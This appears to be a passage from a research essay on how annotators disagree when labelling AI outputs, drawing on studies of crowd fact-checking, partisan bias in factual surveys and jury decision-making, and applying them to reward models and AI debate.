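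Sometimes the question itself is ambiguous. *Hidden Consensus* gives the example of when Malaysia became independent. One annotator might answer 1957, when the Federation of Malaya gained independence, and another 1963, when Malaysia was formed, without disagreeing about any historical event. In the study, 20 Malaysians judged replies to 107 prompts, and three people judged three replies to each prompt. On 79% of prompts, a majority accepted more than one reply. If the annotators had been made to choose only one reply, the researchers could have mistaken some of this overlap for disagreement.

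**Differing values** often appear in annotators' explanations. For *Just a strange pic* (2025), Wang, Díaz and colleagues recruited 637 people to judge the safety of AI-generated images and analysed their 5,372 comments. Many comments expressed moral concerns or emotions such as fear, and others complained about distorted images. Some concerned a simple matter of fact. For example, one image was supposed to show red paint over a sleeping man, but several people thought it looked like blood. Comments were optional and a third of the annotators left none, so these reasons may not be typical.

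Differing factual beliefs are much harder to find in these studies, none of which reports what share of disagreement such beliefs cause. Oesterling and colleagues sort disagreements into mistakes in doing the task, unclear policy and differing values. None of these categories covers two people who understand the policy and share its aims but believe different things about the world. In one of their examples, a chatbot suggested tea for a cough, and college-educated annotators called the reply unsafe while those with less education called it safe. Oesterling and colleagues present this as a difference in perspective, but the two groups may have disagreed about whether tea helps or how dangerous a cough can be.

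The subjects of the conversations are only a rough guide to how much disagreement comes from differing factual beliefs. Experts classified about 7% of the DICES conversations as being about misinformation and another 7% as medical. Adding the two figures wouldn't give an estimate, because factual beliefs could also affect ratings of political conversations and may have had no effect on ratings of many medical ones. To measure the share directly, researchers would need to ask annotators what they believe about the disputed fact as well as which reply they prefer. They could then give some annotators evidence about the fact and see whether their preferences changed.

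### Predicting an individual's label

Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues (2025) found in *Beyond Demographics* that demographic traits are a poor guide to how individuals label. They trained a language model, Llama 3 8B, to predict 147,297 labels from 2,614 annotators on five tasks, including the DICES safety ratings. Giving the model each annotator's age, gender, race and education improved its predictions about people whose labels it had already seen, but mainly for those with unusual combinations of traits, which the model could use to identify them. Giving it an ID number for each of these people helped much more. The traits made almost no difference to predictions about new annotators. Developers therefore may not be able to correct an unbalanced pool of annotators by adjusting for demographic traits.

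Differences between groups of annotators can still be large enough to change which answer a reward model scores higher. Suppose 60% of one group and 45% of another group of equal size prefer the accurate answer. Knowing someone's group raises the accuracy of a guess about their choice only from 52.5% to 57.5%. But a reward model trained on the first group would score the accurate answer 0.41 log-odds above the other answer, and one trained on the second would score it 0.20 below.

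Orlikowski and colleagues also didn't test political views or beliefs about facts, which might predict ratings of factual answers better than demographic traits do. For example, an annotator's opinion of vaccines probably predicts how they will rate vaccine advice better than their age does.

### Remedies for questions with a true answer

The simplest way to deal with disagreement is to take a majority vote before training, but this erases doubt by turning a 60–40 split into 100–0. The formula then sets no limit on the winning answer's lead. Majority voting works well only if most annotators are right. When Muhumuza and colleagues trained a model on majority labels, it misclassified some posts at the boundary between hate speech and offensiveness, with an average confidence of 71%.

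The developer can instead train on the full distribution, so that the model learns that annotators split 60–40. In the same study, this lowered average confidence in those errors to 65%. Accuracy on all disputed posts stayed at about 58%, although accuracy is hard to interpret when the annotators disagree. For a factual question, the distribution is most useful as a warning, because a developer could keep disputed questions out of training or send them to specialists. But a claim that 40% of annotators support doesn't necessarily have a 40% chance of being true. The warning would also miss a false belief that nearly everyone shares.

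A third approach is **modelling each annotator** separately. Muhumuza and colleagues did this for 106 annotators and averaged the predictions. Confidence in the boundary errors fell to about 50%, but accuracy on disputed posts also fell, to 54.5%. They point out that averaging can cancel out the minority views that the individual models have learned.

Models of individual annotators could be more useful for factual questions if the developer also had reference answers to some questions. The developer could then find out which annotators tend to be right about a subject and give them more weight. Without reference answers, the models preserve false beliefs along with true ones. If the developer used these models to personalise the chatbot, it would tell parents who believe in spacing out vaccines that they are right.

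Gordon and colleagues proposed **jury learning** in 2022. As Muhumuza and colleagues describe it, the system models every annotator and lets the developer decide how much weight each demographic group receives. The developer therefore chooses the makeup of the panel openly instead of leaving it to who happened to be recruited. This suits questions where annotators' authority comes from the groups they represent.

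On a factual question, however, the choice of jury can determine the answer, as it did in the two-group panel. A jury of annotators with good track records on the subject would be easier to defend than one that mirrors the population, but the developer would need reference answers to select those annotators.

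## Whether politically mixed crowds can judge factual claims

Annotation records rarely show which disagreements come from different beliefs about facts. Research on fact-checking provides some of the missing evidence, because checking a post resembles rating a chatbot's factual answers. Social media companies can't hire enough professionals to check everything people post, so researchers have tested whether ordinary people from both parties could do some of the work.

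### Small crowds and professional fact-checkers

In *Scaling up fact-checking using the wisdom of crowds*, Allen, Arechar and colleagues (2021) recruited 1,128 Americans online and asked each of them to rate the accuracy of 20 articles from a set of 207. Facebook's algorithms had flagged the articles because they concerned politics or health, looked likely to mislead, or had spread widely. Participants saw only the headline and opening sentence, and half of them also saw the publisher's name. They rated each article on seven scales, which the researchers averaged. Three professional fact-checkers rated the same articles after researching each one for up to half an hour.

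The researchers then formed politically balanced crowds and correlated their average ratings with the fact-checkers' average ratings. A correlation of 1 means two sets of ratings rise and fall together perfectly, and 0 means they are unrelated. The fact-checkers' ratings correlated with one another at 0.62 on average. A crowd of eight people who knew the publisher reached 0.58, and a crowd of twelve who didn't know it reached 0.57. Neither figure was significantly below 0.62. A crowd of 22 who knew the publisher reached 0.66, which was significantly above 0.62.

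This comparison favours the crowd, as Resnick, Alfayez and colleagues (2021) point out in *Searching For or Reviewing Evidence Improves Crowdworkers' Misinformation Judgments*. It compares the crowd with the average of three fact-checkers, which is less noisy than one person's ratings, but compares each fact-checker with only one other. If the three were equally reliable, a correlation of 0.66 with their average would correspond to about 0.57 with any one of them. Data in the appendix to Allen and colleagues' paper confirm that the crowd did slightly worse than a single fact-checker when both were compared with one other fact-checker. That is still a good result for people who spent about 36 seconds on each article, and ten ratings cost only about 90 cents.

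Democrats agreed with the fact-checkers more than Republicans did, but a crowd of 26 Democrats did not match the fact-checkers significantly better than a politically balanced crowd of the same size. Choosing people who knew more about politics made no significant difference either. Allen and colleagues explain that the weaker raters' errors were largely unrelated to one another and so cancelled out. They expect partisan distortions to cancel out too, because the two US parties are roughly equal in size. They warn that in a country where one group greatly outnumbers another, the average rating could reflect the majority's false beliefs. The researchers assigned articles to raters, which makes coordinated voting harder than on a live platform where volunteers choose what to rate.

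### Fact-checkers disagree too

All three fact-checkers gave the same verdict on 49.3% of the articles, choosing from "true", "misleading", "false" and "can't tell". Two of the three agreed on another 42.0%, and all three differed on the remaining 8.7%. Two fact-checkers picked at random would therefore agree about 63% of the time. Allen and colleagues had them discuss their differences in a trial round and found that the disagreements were reasoned rather than careless. Other professionals disagree to a similar extent. Ratings of the same articles by four experienced journalists had a correlation of 0.67, and an earlier comparison of the fact-checking organisations FactCheck.org and PolitiFact found a correlation of 0.66. The three fact-checkers' ratings were less correlated on political articles (0.56) than on other articles (0.69).

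This problem affects any study that scores people or AI systems against a reference answer, including the debate experiments. If a researcher hires one fact-checker to label a set of articles like these and a crowd agrees with the labels 63% of the time, the crowd will look mediocre, but a second fact-checker would have done no better. Correlations have a ceiling for the same reason. If each fact-checker's rating is a shared professional view plus independent noise, the ratings of someone who knew the shared view perfectly would correlate with a single fact-checker's ratings at only √0.62, or about 0.79.

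Using more experts makes the reference answers steadier. The average ratings of the three fact-checkers correlated at 0.81 with those of the four journalists. Researchers can also separate the articles on which experts agree from the rest, as Allen and colleagues did. They measured how often a crowd gave a higher rating to an article that most fact-checkers called true than to one that most did not. Large crowds did so 90% to 92% of the time for articles on which the fact-checkers were unanimous, and 74% to 78% of the time for the others.

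The lower figure could reflect mistakes by the crowd, mistakes in the reference answers, or articles too ambiguous to have one right verdict. A study could avoid this problem by keeping only the unanimous verdicts, but it would probably lose many of the political disputes that matter most for a polarised pool. Adding experts doesn't help if they all lean the same way, because the reference answers will lean that way too, and raters with opposite views will look less accurate than they are.

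### Searching for evidence alone or together

Resnick and colleagues tested whether looking at evidence would bring liberals and conservatives closer together. They combined the Facebook articles with a second collection, making 368 in total. Under each of three methods, 18 liberals, 18 moderates and 18 conservatives rated how misleading each article was on a scale from 1 to 7. In the first method, raters only skimmed the article. In the second, they also spent up to five minutes searching for evidence. In the third, they reviewed up to four links the searchers had found, including each group's most popular link.

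Four journalists also searched for evidence and rated the articles. To compare crowds with journalists on equal terms, the researchers scored both by how well they predicted the ratings of one left-out journalist.

| | No research | Searched alone | Reviewed shared links |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation between liberal and conservative averages | 0.82 | 0.88 | 0.90 |
| One rater's correlation with a journalist | 0.46 | 0.52 | 0.52 |
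| Raters needed to match one journalist | 7.7 | 3.4 | 3.8 |
| Raters needed to match two journalists | more than 54 | 7.1 | 13.6 |
| Raters needed to match three journalists | more than 54 | 15.2 | more than 54 |

Both kinds of research increased agreement between liberals and conservatives. Their average ratings would never correlate perfectly, because even the averages of two random groups of 18 searchers correlated at only 0.94. But a correlation doesn't show whether one group's ratings are consistently higher than the other's. If conservatives had rated every article one point more misleading than liberals did, the figures in the table would be the same.

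A developer who wanted the two sides to agree would choose the shared links, but crowds whose members searched alone matched the journalists better. About 15 people searching alone did as well as a panel of three journalists, while 54 people with shared links did not. Individual raters were equally good under both methods, so the difference must come from how their errors combined. Resnick and colleagues suggest that people who looked at the same links made some of the same mistakes.

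A standard formula for averages supports this explanation. If one rater correlates with a journalist at r, and two raters correlate with each other at c, the average of k raters correlates with the journalist at

r√k / √(1 + (k − 1)c)

A single rater's agreement with the journalists, r, was about 0.52 under both methods. Resnick and colleagues measured agreement between raters, which can stand in for c, at 0.46 when people searched alone and 0.51 when they shared links. With these values, the formula puts the agreement between a crowd of 18 and the journalists at 0.74 for searching alone and 0.71 for sharing links. Even infinitely large crowds would reach only about 0.77 and 0.73. Sharing links made raters agree more with each other but not with the journalists, so each additional rater contributed less new information.

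The searchers may have been more careful people, which could explain part of the benefit of searching. Only 28% of the people assigned to search passed the entry test, compared with 41% of those assigned just to read and 39% of those assigned to review links. The instructions also asked searchers to look for evidence on both sides, which might help explain why searching improved judgments here but made evaluators in the study by Recchia and colleagues more confident even in wrong answers.

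### Bias or lack of expertise

Liberals' and conservatives' average judgments correlated less strongly on the 109 political articles than on the non-political articles in the same collection. The correlations on political articles were 0.69 with no research, 0.81 when people searched alone and 0.79 when they reviewed shared links, compared with 0.90, 0.93 and 0.98 on non-political articles.

Searching thus brought the two sides much closer on political news, but it barely changed how well they matched the journalists. One rater's correlation with a journalist was 0.42 without searching and 0.43 with it, and it took about 15 people to match two journalists either way. With so few articles, the study could have missed a small improvement. Still, the result is a reason not to treat agreement between parties as a measure of accuracy.

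Liberals agreed with the journalists more closely than conservatives did. On political articles, two or three liberals did as well as one journalist, while 18 conservatives did not, whichever method they used. The conservatives may have known less about the subjects or been worse at judging sources. Or the journalists may have shared the liberals' political bias, which would make the liberals look more accurate than they were.

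Resnick and colleagues interpret their results with the model of truth, group offset and noise described earlier, and they divide the offset into ideological bias and imperfect expertise. They admit that they can't tell the two apart or determine which group's average was closer to the truth. They also suggest that where a judgment is partly subjective, such as whether misinformation is harmful, showing how the groups differ may be better than removing the offset.

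Both explanations would produce the same ratings, but they call for different responses. If conservatives lacked expertise, a developer could train them or give them better tools. If the journalists were biased, training conservatives to match them would spread the bias to the whole panel.

### Why another study found that crowds did worse

Godel, Sanderson and colleagues (2021) reached a more pessimistic conclusion in *Moderating with the Mob*. They collected 12,883 ratings of 135 popular news stories within 72 hours of publication, before other fact-checkers were likely to have examined them. The stories came from low-quality sources that leaned left, leaned right or had no clear slant. About 90 American adults and a panel of professional fact-checkers judged each story, and the professionals' most common verdict served as the reference answer.

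*A Modest Ox* (Tech Policy Press, 2021) reports that the crowds' most common answer was right less than 63% of the time. Balancing the crowds politically did not raise their accuracy above that level, and crowds of people with high political knowledge reached 64%. By comparison, a single professional agreed with the other professionals' most common verdict 72.8% of the time. The best machine-learning models trained on the crowd's answers reached 68%, compared with 69.4% for a professional on the same stories.

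Resnick and colleagues argue that their results conflict less with the two earlier studies than they appear to. Allen and colleagues scored their crowds against a steadier target than the one they used for individual fact-checkers, which made the crowds look better. Godel and colleagues also used slightly different targets for crowds and professionals, although it isn't clear which group this helped.

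Chance is another possible explanation. A score of 65% on 135 stories has a margin of error of about 8 percentage points, so two equally good judges could easily score 62% and 69%. The small number of professionals adds uncertainty, because one or two with unusual opinions could change the benchmark.

The choice of stories also affected the results. Resnick and colleagues' collection included 98 of the same stories from low-quality sources. It took about 16 people who did no research to match one journalist on these, roughly twice as many as for all the articles. The journalists also found these stories harder, and their ratings correlated with one another at 0.47 instead of 0.65. But when raters searched for evidence, 19 of them could match three journalists even on these stories.

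It is still unclear how much a crowd's accuracy depends on when it judges a claim. Raters in the more positive studies saw articles weeks or months after publication, when a search might turn up a correction. Godel and colleagues asked for judgments while the stories were new. People overseeing advanced AI may often have to judge new claims too. If crowds do well mainly by finding out what professionals have already concluded, their success with older articles is weak evidence of how they would judge a new scientific claim.

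### Exchanging answers within one party

In all these studies, people judged alone. In "The Wisdom of Partisan Crowds" (2019), Joshua Becker and colleagues tested what happens when members of the same party see one another's answers. A common fear is that such groups reinforce their members' biases. The researchers asked politically charged factual questions, such as how much unemployment changed under Barack Obama. Participants in all-Democratic or all-Republican groups could then revise their answers after seeing the rest of the group's answers (University of Pennsylvania, *Echo chambers may not be as dangerous as you think*, 2019).

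After people conferred only with members of their own party, their individual answers became 35% more accurate and moved closer to the other party's. Letting the Democrats and Republicans on an evenly split panel confer separately might therefore improve the panel's judgments rather than entrench them.

The 35% gain doesn't show how much a developer would benefit, though. When people move towards their group's average, their average individual error shrinks even if the group's average doesn't change. Suppose the right answer is 20, and three people guess 10, 22 and 40. Their average is 24. If all three switch to 24, their average individual error falls from 10.7 to 4, but the group's average is still 24. A developer who already averages people's answers would benefit only if the group's average moved towards the truth.

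Whether exchanging answers improves or reduces accuracy also depends on the group. In *The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence*, Almaatouq, Rahimian and colleagues (2022) reanalysed four experiments with a total of 2,885 people. They found that the effect depends jointly on how concentrated influence is in the network and how the initial estimates are distributed.

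### Whether partisans believe their answers

Becker cautioned that participants in the experiment were motivated to be accurate. People answering an ordinary survey may care more about supporting their party. If some partisan disagreement is insincere, developers could reduce it by changing how they ask for judgments, without changing anyone's beliefs.

Prior, Sood and Khanna (2015), in *You Cannot be Serious*, measured partisan bias in two national surveys during George W. Bush's presidency, using factual questions on topics such as the unemployment rate and the federal debt. They defined bias as the share of answers that erred in favour of a person's party minus the share that erred against it. Among partisans who received no special encouragement, these shares were 39.6% and 28.1%, a bias of 11.5 percentage points. When the researchers paid people one or two dollars for each correct answer,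 bias fell to 6.1 points and the share of correct answers rose from 32.3% to 36.5%.

The second survey also tested a cheaper alternative to payment. Some participants read a message saying that the questions had right and wrong answers and that accuracy was very important to the researchers. This reduced bias from 9.9 to 3.4 points, about as much as payment did, but the share of correct answers hardly changed (33.2% without the message and 33.5% with it). The message could still help a panel dominated by one party, because the panel's errors would otherwise lean in one direction.

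Mentioning President Bush in the questions roughly halved the effects of both payment and the message, although this difference could be due to chance. If the difference is real, annotators may be more partisan when a chatbot's answer names a politician than when it gives the same fact without naming one.

Payment can narrow the partisan gap even if people didn't know the right answer all along. Prior and colleagues note that a Democrat who doesn't know the unemployment rate might assume it is high because a Republican is president, then think more carefully when money is at stake. Bullock, Gerber and colleagues (2015), in *Partisan Bias in Factual Beliefs*, paid people both for correct answers and for saying "don't know". This sharply reduced the gap between Democrats and Republicans, and showed that people often recognise how little they know. Annotators who must choose between two answers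 can't say that they don't know, so a developer may mistake their partisan guesses for beliefs.

Later experiments found that the effect of payment varies by subject:

- Peterson and Iyengar (2021) paid for correct answers about climate change, voter fraud and other disputed topics. According to Rholes and Wabitsch (2026), in *When Talk Isn’t Cheap*, this reduced the gap between parties by about a third.
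- Farjam and Bravo (2024), in *Do you really believe that?*, studied 902 Americans. Democrats and Republicans differed in their unpaid opinions about global warming, but not significantly in their paid estimates of how much temperatures had risen. On the relationship between states' racial composition and their homicide rates, the parties' paid estimates still differed.
- Rholes and Wabitsch asked people to predict inflation before and after the 2024 presidential election. Under a fixed fee, Democrats' average prediction rose from 1.7% to 11.6% when the presidency changed hands, while Republicans' fell from 6.0% to −2.1%. Paying for accuracy reduced the gap between the parties' predictions by about 70%.

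These figures don't give a general estimate of how much disagreement is insincere. For example, Farjam and Bravo asked about agreement with a statement in the unpaid question but asked for a number in the paid one, so the wording may explain part of the difference. In another experiment, Rholes and Wabitsch found that the remaining disagreement was concentrated among people who were pessimistic about the economy and those whose party was out of power. Rholes and Wabitsch interpret this disagreement as sincere but biased belief.

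Payment also rewards people for predicting the answer key, whether or not they believe it. Someone who thinks a government agency invents its temperature records can still earn the money by guessing the agency's figure. Farjam and Bravo asked participants how much they trusted the agencies to account for this. The answer key for vaccine questions could also change, as the CDC's position on vaccines and autism did.

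A developer can pay for accuracy only on questions that have reference answers, and people may dispute the choice of answers. Allen and colleagues decided not to pay people for agreeing with fact-checkers, because critics who accuse fact-checkers of liberal bias could then have accused the crowd of it too. Developers can ask annotators to be accurate, and let them say that they don't know, without having reference answers.

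## What jury research shows about strangers who must settle facts

Courts also need factual verdicts from people who disagree, and they rarely have a known correct answer to check those verdicts against. Jurors don't choose one another, and nobody expects them to arrive with the same beliefs about the police or medicine. Most juries still reach a verdict, so research on them can help show which kinds of agreement a panel needs.

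### What a trial uses in place of prior agreement

Before a US trial, the judge and the lawyers question prospective jurors in a procedure called voir dire. The judge dismisses anyone who seems unable to be fair, and each side can reject a limited number of others without giving a reason. Since *Batson v. Kentucky*, a 1986 Supreme Court decision, lawyers may not reject people because of their race.

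Screening still leaves jurors with many different beliefs. Murthy, Krishnamaneni and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Juror Predisposition Using Machine Learning*, asked 410 people about their backgrounds and their views on workplace fairness, then had them decide a written case about an employee's dismissal. Three professional jury consultants saw only the questionnaires and predicted which side each person would favour. Their majority prediction was right for 69.3% of the 137 jurors in the test, and a statistical model trained on other jurors' answers was right for 81.8%. Always predicting the more common verdict would have been right about 57% of the time. The researchers left out jurors who sided with neither party, which probably made prediction easier. But people's views before they saw any evidence were clearly strongly related to how they voted.

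Once the trial starts, the court controls what jurors learn about the case. They all hear the same witnesses and see the same exhibits, and the judge tells them not to do their own research. Rules of evidence exclude some material, such as many second-hand reports of what somebody said. In many courts, experts may testify only if the judge finds their methods reliable. The two sides can agree on some facts in advance, so the jury doesn't have to decide them. Each side's lawyer presents a case and cross-examines the other side's witnesses.

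At the end of the trial, the judge explains the law and the burden of proof, which determines what jurors must do if they remain unsure. In a criminal case, they must acquit unless the prosecution has proved guilt beyond a reasonable doubt. A decision rule sets how many jurors must agree. Since *Ramos v. Louisiana* in 2020, every US state has needed a unanimous jury to convict someone of a serious crime.

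AI debate has some of these features.

| Feature of a trial | In AI debate |
|---|---|
| Screening of jurors | Varies; researchers have selected judges for careful work or for their beliefs |
| One common record | Yes, if all judges read the same transcript |
| Rules on admissible evidence | Mostly missing |
| Opposing advocates | Yes |
| Instructions | Yes, but usually without a burden of proof |
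| Rule for deciding | Needed only when several people judge; usually a majority vote |

The lack of rules on evidence matters most for a polarised pool. In the COVID-19 experiment, the debaters could quote misinformation as well as reliable sources, and nobody decided which to allow. In a trial about a vaccine injury, jurors wouldn't have to agree beforehand on whether to trust the CDC, because the judge would decide whether to admit its data. A developer could appoint someone to make such decisions for debates. But people who distrust the CDC might also distrust whoever admitted its data, and jurors can always give admitted evidence no weight.

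A burden of proof would be easier to borrow. The developer could tell judges to reject a claim about a drug's safety unless the debater defending it had removed any reasonable doubt. Judges who disagreed about how likely the claim was to be true could still agree that nobody had proved it. However, they would also reject many true claims.

### Different facts from the same video

Jurors who see the same evidence may still disagree about the facts. In 2001, police in Georgia chased a driver named Victor Harris for about nine miles after he refused to stop for speeding. Officer Timothy Scott ended the chase by ramming Harris's car, and Harris, who was paralysed in the crash, sued him. In *Scott v. Harris* (2007), eight of the nine Supreme Court justices ruled for Scott without a trial because they thought the police video showed the danger to the public so clearly that no reasonable jury could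 side with Harris. Justice Stevens watched the same video and disagreed. The majority put the video online so that people could see it for themselves.

For *Whose Eyes Are You Going to Believe?* (2009), Kahan, Hoffman and Braman showed the video to about 1,350 US adults, along with a list of facts that both sides accepted. About 75% agreed that the danger Harris posed justified risking his life to end the chase. The table shows average answers to two of the questions, on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 6 (strongly agree). "Hierarchs" favour a society with clear ranks and roles, and "egalitarians" oppose one.

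| Viewers | Harris put the public at great risk of death | The danger justified how Scott ended the chase |
|---|---|---|
| White | 5.03 | 4.55 |
| Black | 4.42 | 3.51 |
| Republicans | 5.14 | 4.82 |
| Democrats | 4.85 | 4.07 |
| Hierarchs | 5.05 | 4.73 |
| Egalitarians | 4.90 | 4.14 |

The gaps widen when several traits go together. Kahan and colleagues used a statistical model to estimate how people with particular combinations of traits would answer. They estimated that 65% of liberal Black women in the Northeast with modest incomes and egalitarian views would consider the use of force unjustified, compared with fewer than 20% of wealthy, conservative white men in the West with hierarchical views. The study may have included few people who fitted either profile exactly.

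The viewers disagreed less about the danger than about what it justified. When Kahan and colleagues controlled for other traits, hierarchical or egalitarian views made no significant difference to whether people thought Harris had endangered the public, but they did make a difference to all the other answers, including who was more at fault and whether the chase was worth the risk. Those questions depend on values as well as facts, so the study is weaker evidence of disagreement about facts than it may seem. Traits also predicted individuals' answers poorly. Together, all the traits, including race, income, party and worldview, explained at most 14% of the variation in answers to any question.

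Kahan and colleagues stress that their viewers heard no lawyers and never discussed the case, so the results don't predict what a jury would decide. But they do suggest that a jury would probably start out divided. If a quarter of the population thinks the force was unjustified, about 97% of randomly chosen twelve-person juries would include at least one person who thinks so. Kahan and colleagues argue that the Supreme Court should have let such people try to persuade the other jurors instead of calling their view unreasonable.

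In *They Saw a Protest* (2012), Kahan, Hoffman and colleagues ran a stronger test, because they changed what people believed about a video without changing the video. About 200 people acted as jurors in a lawsuit by protesters against the police who had broken up their demonstration. The researchers told half of them that the protesters opposed abortion and were outside an abortion clinic, and told the others that the protesters opposed the military's ban on openly gay service members and were outside a recruitment centre. The Cultural Cognition Project's *I see "They Saw a Protest"* explains that the researchers cut the video from 90 minutes of footage of real demonstrations, then checked that viewers would believe either story.

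Jurors' reports of what they saw depended on whether they were likely to sympathise with the protesters. Among jurors who valued hierarchy and put the community before the individual, 39% saw protesters blocking pedestrians at the "abortion clinic" and 74% saw it at the "recruitment centre". Among jurors with egalitarian and individualistic values, the figures were 76% and 45%. Each percentage could be wrong by 20 points because it comes from only about 25 people, as the researchers divided jurors into four cultural groups and two versions of the story. But the two groups' answers shifted in opposite directions between the versions, as the researchers had predicted.

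Everyone in this experiment accepted that the video was real, but they still disagreed about what it showed. Part of the reason may be that "blocking" is ambiguous when a pedestrian has to step around someone. The jurors also had nothing to gain by being accurate, so some may have answered to support a side, like the survey respondents whose partisan bias shrank when researchers paid for correct answers. A developer might get more agreement by asking a narrower question, such as whether anyone stood in the doorway.

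### Judges who share a method

Professional training may reduce this kind of bias. In *"Ideology" or "Situation Sense"?*, Kahan, Hoffman and colleagues compared how 253 sitting judges and 800 members of the public decided whether somebody had broken an ambiguous law. In one case, they had to decide whether leaving reusable water bottles in a desert wildlife preserve counted as dumping debris. Construction workers building a border fence left the bottles in one version, and an aid group left them for migrants in the other. A second case, about a police officer who leaked confidential information, varied whether the recipient was for or against abortion.

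*They saw a statutory ambiguity*, from the Cultural Cognition Project, found that the public's answers followed their cultural values but the judges' answers didn't. Judges tended to find no violation in the first case and a violation in the second, whatever their values and whichever version they read. Lawyers answered much as judges did, and law students fell between lawyers and the public. Yet the same judges were as divided as the public over the risks of climate change and of legalising marijuana.

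This is some of the best evidence that people can reach the same verdicts through a shared procedure while disagreeing about much else. But the researchers gave the judges the facts of each case and asked them to interpret a rule. It is unclear whether legal training would also have made them agree about what the protest video showed. The training also took years, and the middling results for law students suggest that a few pages of annotation guidelines would achieve less.

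### Who sits on the jury

If people take different facts from the same evidence, verdicts should depend on who is judging. Anwar, Bayer and Hjalmarsson (2010), in *The Impact of Jury Race in Criminal Trials*, studied this by comparing jury pools, the larger groups from which lawyers choose jurors. Pools make a better test than juries because their makeup depends largely on which residents the court happens to call that day, while lawyers choose jurors with the case in mind. The study covered more than 700 felony trials in two Florida counties between 2000 and 2010, with pools of about 27 people and juries of six, according to Queen Mary University of London's *All white juries in parts of the US convict black defendants more*.

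Juries drawn from all-white pools convicted Black defendants 16 percentage points more often than white defendants. When the pool included at least one Black person, the gap disappeared. These are the unadjusted conviction rates from the version published in 2012:

| Jury pool | Black defendants convicted | White defendants convicted |
|---|---|---|
| No Black members | 81% | 66% |
| At least one Black member | 71% | 73% |

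Defendants of both races were affected, and white defendants did worse when the jury pool was racially mixed. The evidence against defendants should have been about equally strong on average across pools, so some of them would have received a different verdict with a different pool. The study can't show which verdicts were correct, and it covers only two counties with small Black populations. A single Black person in a pool of 27 often won't end up on the jury, so part of the effect may come from lawyers' choices about whom to reject. For example, a prosecutor who rejects that person has one fewer rejection to use on someone else.

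Politics can affect verdicts too. In Swedish district courts, a professional judge usually sits with three lay judges appointed by political parties. *Politics in the Courtroom* (Anwar, Bayer and Hjalmarsson, 2019) examines the district court in Gothenburg, which assigns lay judges to cases at random. Young defendants and those with Arabic-sounding names were convicted substantially more often when the panel included a member of the Sweden Democrats, a nationalist party. In cases with a female victim, convictions rose markedly when the panel included a member of the feminist Left Party.

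Anwar and colleagues also found that members of these two parties shifted the votes of more centrist colleagues towards their positions. Other lay judges switched sides when their votes could no longer change the outcome, apparently to make the decision unanimous, so a unanimous verdict can make a panel look more convinced than it was. A developer who wants to know how much overseers agree should record each person's answer before the group talks.

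### How often juries agree with judges

These studies show that a jury's composition can change its verdict, but they don't measure how often a typical jury is wrong. Researchers have usually studied this by comparing juries with judges. For *The American Jury* (1966), Harry Kalven and Hans Zeisel asked judges in 3,576 US criminal trials how they would have decided without a jury. If each hung jury is counted as half a conviction and half an acquittal, judge and jury agreed in 78% of cases, with 64% for conviction and 14% for acquittal. In another 19%, the jury acquitted someone the judge would have convicted, and in only 3% did the jury convict someone the judge would have acquitted.

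Theodore Eisenberg and colleagues repeated part of the study with more than 300 trials from four US courts. In *Judge-Jury Agreement in Criminal Cases* (2005), they reported that judges and juries agreed in roughly 75% of cases, about the same rate as in the earlier study. Judges were again more willing than juries to convict, especially when the evidence was neither strong nor weak.

The juries in Kalven and Zeisel's study agreed with the judges 78% of the time, only 17 percentage points more than chance would produce. The judges would have convicted 83% of defendants, and the juries convicted 67%. Juries that ignored the evidence and convicted 67% of defendants at random would still have agreed with the judges 61% of the time.

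The figure also says little about accuracy. If each case has a single right verdict, one of them was wrong in the 22% of cases where they disagreed, so their average accuracy can't have been above 89%. It could have been much lower, because they may both have been wrong in cases where they agreed. Suppose that judge and jury are equally accurate, each being right with probability p, and that their errors are independent. They agree when both are right or both are wrong, so

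p² + (1 − p)² = 0.78

which gives p ≈ 87%. But judge and jury hear the same witnesses, so they probably make some of the same mistakes, and the same 78% agreement is then compatible with lower accuracy.

Evidence that emerges after a trial is a more independent check. Samuel Gross and colleagues (2014) used exonerations to estimate that at least 4.1% of people sentenced to death in the United States are innocent. A jury had usually convicted these defendants unanimously, and a judge had let the verdict stand. Judge and jury can therefore agree and both be wrong, although the 4.1% figure may not apply to other trials because death-penalty cases are unusual.

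The pattern of disagreement also has more than one explanation. Juries might have found the same evidence less convincing than the judge did, or they might have found guilt just as likely but required more certainty before convicting. Only the first would be a disagreement about facts. A developer who compares annotators' "safe" or "unsafe" labels with those of experts faces the same ambiguity, and could reduce it by asking for a probability as well as a label.

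### Why most juries reach a verdict

Few juries are hung, meaning unable to agree on a verdict. Kalven and Zeisel found that 5.5% were. In *Are Hung Juries a Problem?* (2002), Paula Hannaford-Agor and colleagues at the National Center for State Courts, a US research organisation, reported an average of 6.2% across 30 large urban counties. In four courts they studied more closely, 8% of juries were hung on every charge and 13% on at least one. They traced the deadlocks mainly to weak or ambiguous evidence, poor relations among the jurors, and concerns about whether the law was fair, so disagreement about facts was only part of the problem.

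These low rates are an encouraging sign that strangers can settle factual questions, but jurors in most trials face an easier kind of question than a polarised pool would. Jurors haven't argued for years about whether a particular man robbed a particular shop, and neither political party has a position on it. They also spend hours or days on one case, while an annotator may spend a few minutes on each answer.

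Many juries start out divided and end up unanimous. Kalven and Zeisel reconstructed the first votes of 225 juries from interviews with jurors.

| Guilty votes on the first ballot | Number of juries | Acquitted | Hung | Convicted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 26 | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| 1 to 5 | 41 | 91% | 7% | 2% |
| 6 | 10 | 50% | 0% | 50% |
| 7 to 11 | 105 | 5% | 9% | 86% |
| 12 | 43 | 0% | 0% | 100% |

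Only 31% of the juries were unanimous on the first ballot. When the first ballot produced a majority but wasn't unanimous, the majority's choice became the verdict about 87% of the time, and the minority's about 4% of the time. Jurors didn't need to agree at the start to reach a verdict, but the verdict was usually the one a simple vote would have produced. If most jurors begin with the same false belief, discussion will seldom correct it. The short online chats among people who had read the same AI debate made little difference to accuracy either.

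Marla Sandys and Ronald Dillehay (1995) interviewed former jurors in Kentucky and found that most juries had discussed the case before their first ballot. That ballot therefore doesn't always show what jurors thought before they talked, and some persuasion may have happened too early for Kalven and Zeisel to count it.

Discussion can also improve how well jurors handle the evidence. In *On Racial Diversity and Group Decision Making* (2006), Samuel Sommers had 200 people watch a video of the trial of a Black man accused of sexual assault. They then deliberated in 29 mock juries of six, some all white and others with four white and two Black members. On average, the mixed juries talked for longer than the all-white juries (about 50 minutes versus 38), discussed more facts from the case (about 30 versus 26) and made fewer factual errors (about 4 versus 7).

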